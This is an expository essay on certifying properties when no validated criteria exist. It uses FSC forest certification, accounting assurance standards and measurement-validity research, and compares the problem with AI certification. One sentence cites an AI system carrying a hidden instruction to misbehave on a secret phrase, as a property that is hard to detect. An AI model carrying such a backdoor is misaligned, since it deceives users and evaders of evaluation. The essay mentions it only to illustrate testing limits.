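# Certifying compliance with a property when no validated criteria exist for measuring it

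## What a certificate claims and what it needs

A certificate is a statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Timber, organic food and electrical goods carry certificates, and some people have proposed certifying AI systems. Most certificates rest on a test that people have reason to trust. A certifier of electric kettles, for example, knows how to measure their leakage current and what value is too high. Certification is much harder to defend when nobody has agreed on, or tested, a way to tell whether something has the property being certified.

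Forestry provides a clear example. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international organisation founded in 1993, writes rules for responsible forest management. One rule, as currently worded in FSC (2023), requires the manager of a certified forest to maintain or enhance its "high conservation values". These are six kinds of exceptional environmental or social value, including concentrations of rare species and sites that are sacred to local people. Suppose that a certifier, the body that examines an applicant and grants or refuses the certificate, has to decide whether a manager is maintaining these values. It has no guidance on how to recognise them or how much loss would count as a failure to maintain one. It would find a refusal as hard to justify as a certificate. Certifiers were in roughly this position after January 1999, when the FSC introduced the rule before there was working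 guidance on how to apply it.

Certification differs from both auditing and accreditation. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria, and it may or may not end in a certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent to certify. An accreditation body examines the certifier and how it works, so accreditation alone cannot supply a missing way of measuring the property.

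### From principle to threshold

Standards of this kind usually start with a broad principle, such as the FSC's rule on high conservation values, and descend in steps to something an auditor can check. A criterion is a stated means of judging whether a requirement is met. An indicator is something observable that an auditor uses to judge whether a criterion is satisfied, and a threshold is the indicator value that separates a pass from a failure.

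| Step | Forest | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The manager maintains or enhances the high conservation values | The system gives no serious help to people planning cyberattacks |
| Criterion | The manager monitors changes in those values and adapts management to protect them | The system refuses requests for working attack code |
| Indicator | Breeding pairs of a threatened owl in a yearly survey | Share of 500 test requests that the system answers with code that works |
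| Threshold | At least 90% of the pairs in the first survey | At most 1% |

The forest principle and criterion paraphrase the FSC's text. The owl, the AI column and all the numbers are invented for illustration. Each step down is easier to check than the one above it but adds an assumption that may be false. The owl population may hold steady while a rare orchid disappears, and real attackers may word their requests differently from the 500 in the test. Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether the lower steps track the principle. A criterion is validated when evidence shows that it separates cases that have the property from cases that lack it.

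The FSC's international text defines high conservation values by criteria alone. Species diversity counts if it is "significant at global, regional or national levels", but the text gives no figure for significance. The FSC does use thresholds elsewhere. With some exceptions, a forest cannot qualify for certification if it contains natural forest or high conservation value areas converted to another use after 31 December 2020. Two auditors with the same satellite images should mostly agree on whether a conversion happened after that date. They may agree less about the exceptions, one condition of which is "clear, substantial, additional, secure" long-term benefits. The FSC leaves more specific requirements to local documents, and it forbids certifiers to use the international text without an approved set of indicators adapted to national, regional or local conditions.

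A missing threshold also affects what follows a failure. When an FSC certifier finds a failing, it issues a corrective action request, a written demand for repair, and grades it minor or major by severity. Normally, only a major request blocks certification. A certifier that cannot tell how much loss is too much will have trouble deciding whether the loss of a few owls is minor or major.

### Who relies on a certificate

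A timber buyer cannot tell from a plank whether owls still live in the forest it came from. The seller knows more but has an incentive to give a favorable answer, so the buyer needs someone else to check. A hospital choosing an AI system is in much the same position. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the view that a voluntary certification scheme, if rigorous and independent enough, could help people find their way in the AI market and encourage developers to compete on trustworthiness.

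Regulators use certificates differently, because they can make one a condition of sale. NTIA describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. Some respondents to its consultation wanted this for high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run. Others feared that it would protect established companies from new competitors. A regulator that accepts a certificate delegates part of its judgement to the certifier and to whoever wrote the criteria.

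A certificate can also matter to people who may never see it. *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, published by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) for assurance practitioners, gives the example of a victim of child slavery in a company's supply chain. The victim will not read the company's report, but a charity or a politician may read it and act on the victim's behalf. Villagers who draw their water from a certified forest may be in a similar position.

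These groups are all badly placed to notice a mistake. People find out sooner or later that a kettle is faulty, but the owner of the plank will probably never learn that the owls have gone. Bad certificates can therefore circulate for a long time without losing their value to the seller. This is the main reason for having rules about what must be in place before anybody issues a certificate.

### Conformity assessment and specified requirements

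Certifiers take much of their vocabulary from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian standards institute's unmodified version of the current 2020 edition, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". Attestation is the issue of a statement that fulfilment has been demonstrated. Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being certified. If the provider issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. According to a note in the standard, the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a legal guarantee.

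The vocabulary does not define "conformity", and a note places "compliance" outside its scope too. The 2004 edition explained that conformity assessment concerns the fulfilment of specified requirements, not conformity in some wider sense. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that explanation as deleted, but the definition still concerns specified requirements. A certifier therefore certifies that the applicant fulfils the requirements, whatever they are. It certifies that a forest is well conserved or that an AI system is safe only if somebody has written that down as a requirement.

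Specified requirements can be detailed or general, according to another note in the SIST text. "Maintain the high conservation values" is an expectation that the FSC has stated, so it qualifies. Under the definition of inspection, an inspector may determine conformity with general requirements "on the basis of professional judgement". An audit needs requirements that exist before it starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect, but nothing in the definition calls for an indicator or a threshold. A certificate that rested on one experienced ecologist's opinion could therefore count as certification. ISO/IEC 17000 is a vocabulary, so it understandably contains no test of whether a requirement is good enough to certify against, and an applicant or certifier who cites it has shown little about the quality of the requirement.

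### The test of suitable criteria

Accountants work under a stricter standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), which is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is the Malaysian edition. People who are not accountants may choose to follow ISAE 3000, but it does not bind a forest certifier or an AI evaluator who makes no claim to do so. It is still unusually explicit about what an outsider needs before giving a conclusion.

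Narrow amendments to ISAE 3000 on the use of outside experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). A new standard, ISSA 5000, replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability information in reporting periods that begin on or after the same date, according to the IAASB staff's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). A company's report on its forests would normally fall under the new standard. ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects, according to an IAASB (2025) fact sheet, presumably including AI systems.

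ISAE 3000 sets several conditions for accepting work. The practitioner, meaning the person or firm that does the work, must be competent and have no reason to doubt their own independence. The subject must be identifiable and capable of consistent measurement or evaluation. The practitioner must expect to obtain the evidence needed, and the intended users must have access to the criteria. The work must have a rational purpose, which is more likely if the users chose or helped choose the criteria. The criteria must also be suitable, which means having five characteristics.

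Relevance means that the resulting information helps users make decisions. If a buyer wants to know whether rare species survive in a forest, a criterion that the manager plants two seedlings for every tree felled is not relevant. An auditor can easily check the planting, but the buyer still won't know whether the species survive.

Criteria are complete when information prepared under them omits nothing that could reasonably affect its users' decisions. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) describes a mining company that reports on its alignment with the United Nations' development goals but leaves out the goals on poverty, hunger and life below water, even though its production processes could be contaminating water sources. The IAASB uses the example to illustrate professional scepticism, but it also illustrates incomplete criteria, because a criterion that lets a company choose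 which goals to report on is incomplete however sceptical the auditor is.

Reliability here means only that different practitioners who use the criteria in similar circumstances should reach reasonably consistent results. The XRB guidance contrasts two reporting frameworks. Under the first, a company describes its principal risks and uncertainties, with no instructions for identifying them. Under the second, it reports hours of staff training, with definitions of "employees", "training" and the calculation. Two auditors should agree about the hours, but they could easily disagree about which risks are the principal ones. In this respect, the phrase "significant at global, regional or national levels" is much closer to the first framework than to the second.

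A criterion lacks neutrality if it biases the result. For example, if an AI developer must report its system's score on a safety test but may choose which of ten runs to report, the score will make the system look safer than it is, even though anyone can verify the figure.

The result must be understandable to the people who read it. "Habitat integrity index above 0.7" fails this requirement if they cannot find out what goes into the index or what a forest that scores 0.6 has lost.

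The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text also excludes vague descriptions of expectations and judgements based on one individual's experiences. ISAE 3000 differs from the ISO vocabulary here. It leaves plenty of room for professional judgement, including about how much each of the five characteristics matters in a given case, but it does not allow judgement to replace criteria. A certifier who reported that, in its long experience, the forest seemed well managed might meet ISO's definition of certification but would fail this test.

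However, none of the test's five characteristics requires evidence that the criterion works. Two auditors could count owls in the same way and both be wrong about the state of the forest. Practitioners may also presume that criteria set by law are suitable, unless there are signs to the contrary. The same presumption covers criteria from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process, provided that they are relevant to the users' needs. So a criterion that the relevant parties have agreed on can pass without anybody having validated it. The FSC could make a fair case for this presumption, since its members vote on its principles. Contradictory verdicts from two certifiers on similar forests would be a sign that the criteria are unsuitable.

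A practitioner who finds before the work begins that the criteria are unsuitable must discuss the problem with the client, who may be able to fix it. For example, a company whose reporting framework is too general can set up its own process for deciding what to report, and the resulting criteria may then be suitable. Criteria written for a single job must not lead to a misleading report, and ideally the intended users acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. The practitioner can also narrow the work to an aspect of the subject for which suitable criteria exist. If none of this is possible, the practitioner must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law compels acceptance, in which case the report must not refer to ISAE 3000.

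A practitioner who discovers the problem after accepting the engagement must consider withdrawing, where the law permits it. A practitioner who continues must give a qualified conclusion (sound except for a stated matter), an adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer (a refusal to conclude), and cannot give a clean conclusion.

Offering less assurance does not make up for a vague criterion. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, which ends in a positive opinion, from limited assurance, where the practitioner reports only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. That seems right, because a report that nothing came to the practitioner's attention conveys very little if nobody knows what would have counted as a misstatement.

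### Three claims a certificate may make

People use "certified" for claims of different strength. The strongest is that the property is present, for example that the forest's exceptional values are surviving or that the AI system is safe. A weaker claim is that the applicant followed a written standard. The weakest is that somebody carried out a procedure, for example that ecologists walked forty survey lines in May and recorded these species, or that evaluators sent the system 500 requests and got these answers.

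The claim about a procedure requires a clear description of the work and an honest record of the findings, but no criterion for the property. Accountants call this kind of work an agreed-upon procedures engagement and do not class it as assurance. The client agrees to the procedures in advance, and the practitioner reports facts without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what to do and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. The weakness of the procedural claim is that it leaves interpretation to readers, who wanted a certificate because they could not judge for themselves.

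To claim that an applicant followed a standard, a certifier needs requirements that different certifiers would apply in much the same way. Certifiers make this kind of claim under ISO/IEC 17000 and under the definition that NTIA quotes, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. Yet NTIA presents such certification as a way of proving that AI systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner, which is a claim about the property. A certifier can safely infer the property from compliance only if the criteria are valid.

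Whether a certifier can defend itself by saying that it vouched only for the manager's compliance with the standard, and not for the forest, depends on how the standard is written. FSC describes its principles and criteria as performance-based and outcome-orientated, with the focus on results in the field and not on management systems. It requires managers to maintain or enhance high conservation values, so certifying that a manager complies with this rule means certifying that the values are surviving.

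The four criteria under the principle, by contrast, require the manager to assess and record the values, develop effective strategies for them, carry out the strategies, and monitor the outcome. An auditor can verify much of this from documents and interviews. But a manager could do nearly all of it conscientiously while the owls declined, and the auditor would then have to decide whether "effective" required anything beyond the paperwork. A certificate that cites the principle but is based on the paperwork claims more than its evidence supports.

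ISAE 3000 addresses a related problem. When the law prescribes the wording of an assurance report, the practitioner must consider whether users might misunderstand the conclusion. If no added explanation could prevent that, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Such an explanation fits in a report of several pages, but there is little room for one beside a logo on a plank.

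## What makes a criterion valid

Auditors can apply a criterion consistently, and everyone concerned can accept it, even if nobody knows whether it measures the property. Researchers in medicine, psychology and physics have long faced this problem with properties they could not observe directly, and their methods show how far a certifier can validate a criterion.

### Four things that may be missing

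A certifier without validated criteria may lack a definition of the property, an indicator for it, a threshold, or evidence that passing correlates with having the property. The remedy depends on which of these is missing.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) imagined two people who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault on other people, while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not, and more data will not settle their disagreement because they lack a shared definition. Two ecologists would have the same trouble if one thought that a forest keeps its value as long as its rare species are present and the other thought that the species must also be breeding.

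A property can be clearly defined and still have no indicator. For example, an AI system either contains a hidden instruction to misbehave when a user types a secret phrase or it does not, but an evaluator who does not know the phrase may have very little to observe.

The right threshold for a test also depends partly on how bad false positives and missed cases are, which nobody can determine from the test's measurements alone. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) studies two skin tests for tuberculosis. Doctors count the result as positive if a hardened patch on the arm exceeds a fixed size after 48 hours. Raising that size gives fewer healthy people a false positive, but it also misses more sick people.

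A certifier may have a definition, an indicator and a threshold and still lack evidence that the indicator works, because nobody has checked whether applicants that pass have the property more often than applicants that fail. A committee can settle the definition, and often the threshold, by choosing one, but finding out whether the indicator works requires that check.

A criterion can therefore be agreed but not validated, or the reverse. Cronbach and Meehl mention a survey of hunting accidents in Minnesota, in which hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters on one scale of a personality questionnaire. Psychologists had built the scale to identify psychiatric patients with "psychopathic personality". If later studies confirmed that the scale predicts who will shoot someone, a licensing authority would have a validated criterion, but hunters would probably never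 accept it. They would more readily accept a written test on gun safety, even if nobody had checked whether people who pass it have fewer accidents.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that public validation is impossible unless the people who use a concept share substantially the same account of it. Hunters and the authority would have to agree on what counts as a careless hunter before evidence could persuade both sides that the scale detects one, though they would not have to like the scale.

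### Reliability and validity

A criterion is reliable, in the sense of the accountants' test, if different assessors get consistent results from it, and valid if those results are right.

Poor reliability, meaning frequent disagreement between assessors, sets a minimum for their error rate. Suppose that two auditors examine the same 100 forests and reach opposite verdicts on 20 of them. If each forest either has the property or lacks it, one verdict in each disagreement must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. If the auditors had agreed about all 100 forests, however, their error rate could still be anything from zero to 100%, so good reliability does not establish validity.

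People who write standards can make a criterion more reliable in ways that make it less valid. For example, auditors will hardly ever disagree about whether a manager has put up a sign beside a stream, though they may disagree about whether the stream is healthy. Cronbach and Meehl similarly warned that very close agreement among the questions in a single test may lower its validity.

The obvious way to check a criterion's validity is to compare its verdicts with a reference standard, the best available independent way of establishing whether the property is present, but often no such standard exists. In a review of the medical literature, Walter and Irwig noted that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined standard. Without one, researchers often compare two observers instead, and may be tempted to assume that one of them, such as a senior clinician, is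 always right.

Treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as correct distorts the evaluation of a new test. If the clinician wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient and the new test correctly gives a negative result, the researcher will record a missed case against the test. Hui and Walter point out that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers assume the physician is right. A certification scheme that judged a new criterion against its most experienced auditor's opinion would make the same mistake and might reject a criterion that was better than the auditor.

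### The pass rate

Certifiers know how many applicants pass, and it is tempting to read a low pass rate as a sign of rigour. Let *p* be the share of applicants that have the property, *s* the chance that one of these passes, and *f* the chance that an applicant without the property passes. Then

pass rate = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

and the share of certificates that are deserved is *p*·*s* divided by the pass rate. The certifier observes one number, the pass rate, and would need to know three others. Many combinations give the same result. The table shows three of them, each for 1,000 applicants and a pass rate of 45%.

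| | *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.85, *f* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.45, *f* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the property | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, number that pass | 240 | 425 | 135 |
| Applicants without the property that pass | 210 | 25 | 315 |
| Certificates issued | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Certificates deserved | 53% | 94% | 30% |

A buyer can rely on the certificate in the middle column, but the one in the left column is only a little better than a coin toss. The criterion in the right column is worthless, because applicants pass equally often whether or not they have the property. Its certifier could still truthfully advertise that it refuses 55% of applicants.

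Changes in the pass rate are just as hard to interpret. If the rate rises from 45% to 60% over five years, forests may have improved (a rise in *p*), or managers may have learned what auditors look for (a rise in *f*).

With a reference standard, the certifier could estimate *s* and *f* directly. It might pay for exhaustive ten-year surveys of a few dozen forests, then count how many of the good forests and how many of the bad ones its ordinary audit had passed.

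### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests when no reference standard exists, by giving both tests to two groups of people.

When a researcher gives two tests for a disease to everyone in one group, each person has one of four results: positive on both, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. The shares of people with each result must add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. Three numbers are not enough to determine the five unknowns, which are the share of the group that has the disease and each test's false positive and false negative rates.

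Testing a second group with a different disease rate gives three more numbers, for a total of six. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, the only new unknown is the share of the second group that has the disease, so there are also six unknowns. The researcher can usually solve for all of them, but there are two solutions, identical except that "sick" and "healthy" are swapped. The researcher has to choose between them by assuming, for example, that the older test is better than guessing.

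Hui and Walter applied the method to the Mantoux test, the standard skin test for tuberculosis at the time, and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis. The Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and gave false positives in 0.7% of healthy people. The Tine test missed 3.1% of cases and gave false positives in 1.6% of healthy people.

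They could partly check these results, because the sanatorium researchers had also reported on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. In this group, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%, which is close to the estimates. The check covers only missed cases, because false positives can't occur in a group where everyone has the disease.

A certifier could try something similar with two kinds of audit in two regions, but would have to defend strong assumptions. The property must be more common in one region than in the other, or the second region adds no information. Each audit must be equally accurate in both regions, which is doubtful for an audit that relies on bird surveys if one region is open pine and the other is dense rainforest. Above all, the two audits must err independently. Among forests that lack the property, those that pass one audit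 must be no more likely than the rest to pass the other.

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that two tests are independent if they work in unrelated ways, as an X-ray and a blood test do. Their own example used two skin tests, which fit this description poorly because a healthy person whose skin reacts to one may well react to the other.

In the extreme case where two auditors always make the same mistakes, Hui and Walter's method would estimate that neither makes any. Suppose that both rely on a species list supplied by the forest manager and so misjudge the same forests. As in the left column of the table, each passes 80% of the forests that have the property and 30% of those that lack it. Both would then pass the same 45% of forests in a region where 30% have the property, and the same 60% in a region where 60% have it. Because the auditors never disagree, the method would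 conclude that every certificate was deserved, although in the first region only 53% were. The method fits six unknowns exactly to six numbers, so no data would be left over to reveal the problem.

A third kind of audit would help somewhat. Three tests in two populations give 14 independent numbers for 8 unknowns, leaving six to partly check the assumptions. But if all three audits relied on the manager's list, they would still agree perfectly and appear perfectly accurate. To know whether audits are independent, a certifier has to understand how each one works and what could mislead it.

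### Construct validity

Hui and Walter also took for granted that people either have tuberculosis or do not. Many properties that people want certified are less clear-cut. Psychologists met this problem early, because they wanted to measure attributes such as anxiety and intelligence, for which they had neither a reference standard nor an exact definition. (They call the reference standard a "criterion", which is confusing here.)

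Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct and proposed a way to validate tests for it. The researcher states what the construct is supposed to be related to, derives predictions about observable things, and checks whether they come true. The supposed relations form a nomological network, their term for a system of laws that connects the construct to other constructs and to observations. The construct gets its meaning from this network, and a test counts as a measure of the construct if its results match the network's predictions.

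Their main illustration is an imaginary test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That alone is weak evidence that the test measures anxiety, because it might be measuring academic ambition. But scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. Patients with diagnosed anxiety score highest on average, above people with depression and people with no diagnosis. Scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single fact is decisive, and none of the comparisons is a reference standard, but together they make a reasonable case that the test measures proneness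 to anxiety.

An ecologist could test an index of forest health in the same way. The index should fall after heavy logging and be higher in ancient forest than in plantations. It should roughly agree with bird surveys by people who have never seen the index, and it should not depend on how many people the forest's owner employs to write environmental reports.

Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, which is evidence for the test's validity, and coaching that improves only the score, which is evidence against it. A certifier concerned about applicants who learn to pass could check whether managers who hire consultants before an audit end up with better forests or only better audit results.

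When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been badly designed. Researchers may revise the theory and keep the test, but Cronbach and Meehl insisted that they then collect new data. Otherwise, anyone could defend any test by adjusting the theory after each failure.

Validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", as Messick (1990) writes in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test whose scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (the square of 0.40) has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variation does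 reflect it. The share that reflects creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%. Calling a criterion validated therefore means that the evidence is good enough for a particular use.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed these ideas further. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. For example, satellite measurements of tree cover may be valid evidence that nobody has cleared a forest but very poor evidence that its animals are still there. Messick applied the principle beyond examinations to any way of summarising consistent behaviour or attributes, including those of objects and institutions.

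Messick described two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct, as measuring only tree cover leaves out a forest's animals. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a test also responds to something else, as when a history exam is so hard to read that it partly measures reading ability. A small forest owner who knows the land well but writes poor reports could be marked down for this reason. Messick would separate two reasons why small owners might fail more often than large companies: their forests may really be in worse condition, which is a social policy problem for the scheme, or the audit may reward paperwork, which is a validity problem.

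*Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews several critics of construct validation. Under Denny Borsboom's much simpler definition of validity, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. By that definition, a pattern of correlations is at most evidence of validity, and a test could fit a network well while responding to something else. Anna Alexandrova accepts construct validation in principle but complains that people who measure happiness and well-being often skip the theory and rely on what respondents already believe. Validation then becomes a technical exercise with little power to show that a measure is wrong.

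Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty and social exclusion have fuzzy, shifting boundaries and are too varied for a single scale. They recommend several measures, or a table of indices, chosen to suit the purpose. Conservation value is plausibly such a concept. The FSC divides it into six categories, which partly matches their recommendation, but the certifier still has to turn the six into a single decision.

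Cronbach and Meehl also saw no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on a test that has not yet been validated. At best, such a test could suggest something about a person that other evidence would have to confirm. A certifier following this advice could use an unvalidated indicator to choose which forests to examine more closely, but not to decide which ones pass.

### How physicists came to trust thermometers

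Validating a measure of a property that nobody has measured before poses a circular problem. For example, we cannot observe temperature directly as a number, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference depends on a law that connects height with temperature, and to test that law we would need to know the temperature already. The philosopher Hasok Chang examined this problem in a history of the thermometer, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on that book, reproduces many of the original readings.

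The difficulty was practical because thermometers disagreed. Makers could mark 0 °C and 100 °C on any thermometer by putting it in freezing and then boiling water, but the readings in between depended on the liquid inside. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 °C and a water one read 26 °C, so at least two of the three had to be wrong.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested which liquid was best for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture's true temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his reasoning assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing was of little use until this was settled. Settling it would have required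 a thermometer already known to be accurate.

Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, made more progress with fewer assumptions, requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault therefore used only air thermometers above 100 °C.

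Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that Regnault showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct. In effect, he used reliability as a filter, which is legitimate because a type of instrument that gives conflicting readings cannot always be right. The filter might not have produced an answer, since two types of thermometer could each have been perfectly consistent and still disagreed with each other, or every type could have been inconsistent.

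Chang describes the longer history as a series of rough measures that people used to build better ones. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that liquids expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show that one thing is warmer than another without giving a number. They trusted thermoscopes at first because the readings mostly matched their sensations, but they soon used them to correct those sensations. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel warmer in winter than in summer, although thermoscopes show the opposite. Thermometers then added numbers, and comparing them exposed faults in some. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which people start each stage by accepting the previous one and may end by rejecting part of it.

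Cronbach and Meehl had used the same example in 1955, along with one from their own field. Psychologists first took Alfred Binet's intelligence test seriously because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By the 1950s, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for another explanation for the poor schoolwork.

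Philosophers disagree about what iteration achieves. Chang holds that scientists can judge progress only by virtues such as consistency and precision, not by closeness to the truth, because they have no access to the true temperature except through their instruments. Isaac replies that very different methods sometimes converge on the same number, and that this is hard to explain unless the number reflects something in the world. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan's experiments with charged oil drops led to a similar value, although for him the jittering was only a nuisance. The methods depended on different theories, so a single mistaken theory was unlikely to explain the agreement. Hui and Walter's method requires independent errors for much the same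 reason.

The history of thermometry offers some support to a certifier who has to begin with rough criteria, because nobody could have built a good thermometer without first using bad ones. But it took 75 years to get from De Luc to Regnault, and physicists had advantages that certifiers lack. They could repeat an experiment the same afternoon, and they weren't assessing anyone who stood to gain from a favourable result. The early measures also remained open to correction. If physicists had defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer shows, no experiment could have revealed an error in the thermometer. Similarly, if a scheme defines a healthy forest as one that passes its audit, no evidence can show that the audit is wrong.

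### Rules that managers break and rules that do not work

Researchers who study certification distinguish two ways it can fail. A certified manager may not follow the rules, or may follow them without achieving their purpose. Suppose a standard meant to protect streams requires managers to leave a 30-metre-wide strip of forest on each bank. One manager cuts down the strip and hides this from the auditor. Another leaves the strip intact, but mud from logging roads higher up the slope fills the stream anyway.

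Organisation theorists call it policy-practice decoupling when managers ignore their commitments, and means-ends decoupling when managers comply but still miss the goal. Discussion has recently moved from the first to the second, according to RSM's *sustainability labelling*, a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management of Frank Wijen's 2014 paper on sustainability standards. *AI Certification*, a review of AI certification programmes and proposals, describes both as common failures that programmes should be designed to avoid.

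More inspections, surprise visits and harsher penalties can deal with the manager who cuts down the strip, but not with the mud, because the rule itself is at fault. Stricter enforcement may even make matters worse. Wijen argued that compliance trades off against achievement, and the width of the strip shows how this can happen. Any auditor with a tape measure can check 30 metres, but the right width may be 10 metres on flat ground and 60 on a steep slope. Letting managers choose a width that suits the land may be better for streams, but it would make it much harder for auditors to tell when a manager has broken the rule.

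The two failures also differ in how easily a certifier can notice them. Auditors can see the stumps where managers have logged the strip. But if managers keep the strip and the streams fill with mud anyway, auditors will agree with one another and find nothing to correct, and nobody will learn of the failure until someone measures the streams.

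## How a forest standard came to protect values it could not yet identify

Manufacturers were labelling timber as sustainable before anyone had a standard for it. Timothy Synnott, who worked at the FSC until July 2002, recalls in *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (2005) that such claims about tropical wood had little basis. In 1989 he and other foresters surveyed member countries of the International Tropical Timber Organization and found only about 200,000 hectares of tropical moist forest managed for a sustained yield of timber, an area smaller than Luxembourg. Buyers had little reason to believe the sellers, and the FSC offered them independent certifiers who would all apply the same principles.

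The FSC's members vote on those principles in three chambers, economic, environmental and social, each divided between North and South. In *Intact Forest Landscapes*, a discussion paper for the FSC, Davies (2025) counts 671 members in the economic chamber, 332 in the environmental and 277 in the social. A motion needs enough support in every chamber, so a chamber's size does not decide the outcome. In 2022 a proposal to pay for the protection of large intact forests won enough support in the environmental and social chambers but failed in the economic one. This system is good at producing rules that loggers, conservationists and forest peoples can all accept.

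### The principle of 1994

The founding members approved nine principles in September 1994. The ninth required managers to conserve primary forests, well-developed secondary forests and "sites of major environmental, social or cultural significance", and prohibited replacing such areas with plantations or other land uses.

The two criteria contained only rules about planting trees. The first allowed planting in natural forests to fill gaps or help conserve genetic resources, provided that the planting did not significantly alter the ecosystem. The second allowed replanting to regenerate some types of forest. National standards set the acceptable amount or, where none existed, guidelines that the certifier wrote and the FSC approved. Neither criterion included a way to recognise a site of major significance. An assessor who found an old burial ground in a logging area could not tell from them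 whether it qualified, or how close to it the manager could fell trees.

In December 1995 the FSC endorsed a tenth principle, on plantations. By then, in Synnott's view, Principle 9 was plainly the weakest. Its criteria dealt with planting, which the new principle now covered. The FSC had also never settled how much special protection tropical, virgin or old-growth forests should get.

The staff invited suggestions, and members in fourteen countries sent them. An open meeting after the first General Assembly, in June 1996, produced three new versions of the principle, one of which contained the phrase "high conservation values". Participants asked for the phrase to be clearly defined. By January 1998 there had been at least six more drafts, some by staff and some by board members. Each drew more comments, until the process stalled.

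In May 1998 the board tried a more formal approach. It set up a working group with two members from each sub-chamber, written terms of reference and fixed rules for making decisions. The group met in Chetumal, Mexico, that September and finished in three days. It agreed on most of the new text unanimously, and no part received more than one vote against. The board accepted all of it a few days later, the members approved it in a postal ballot, and the new Principle 9 took effect in January 1999.

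### The rule of 1999

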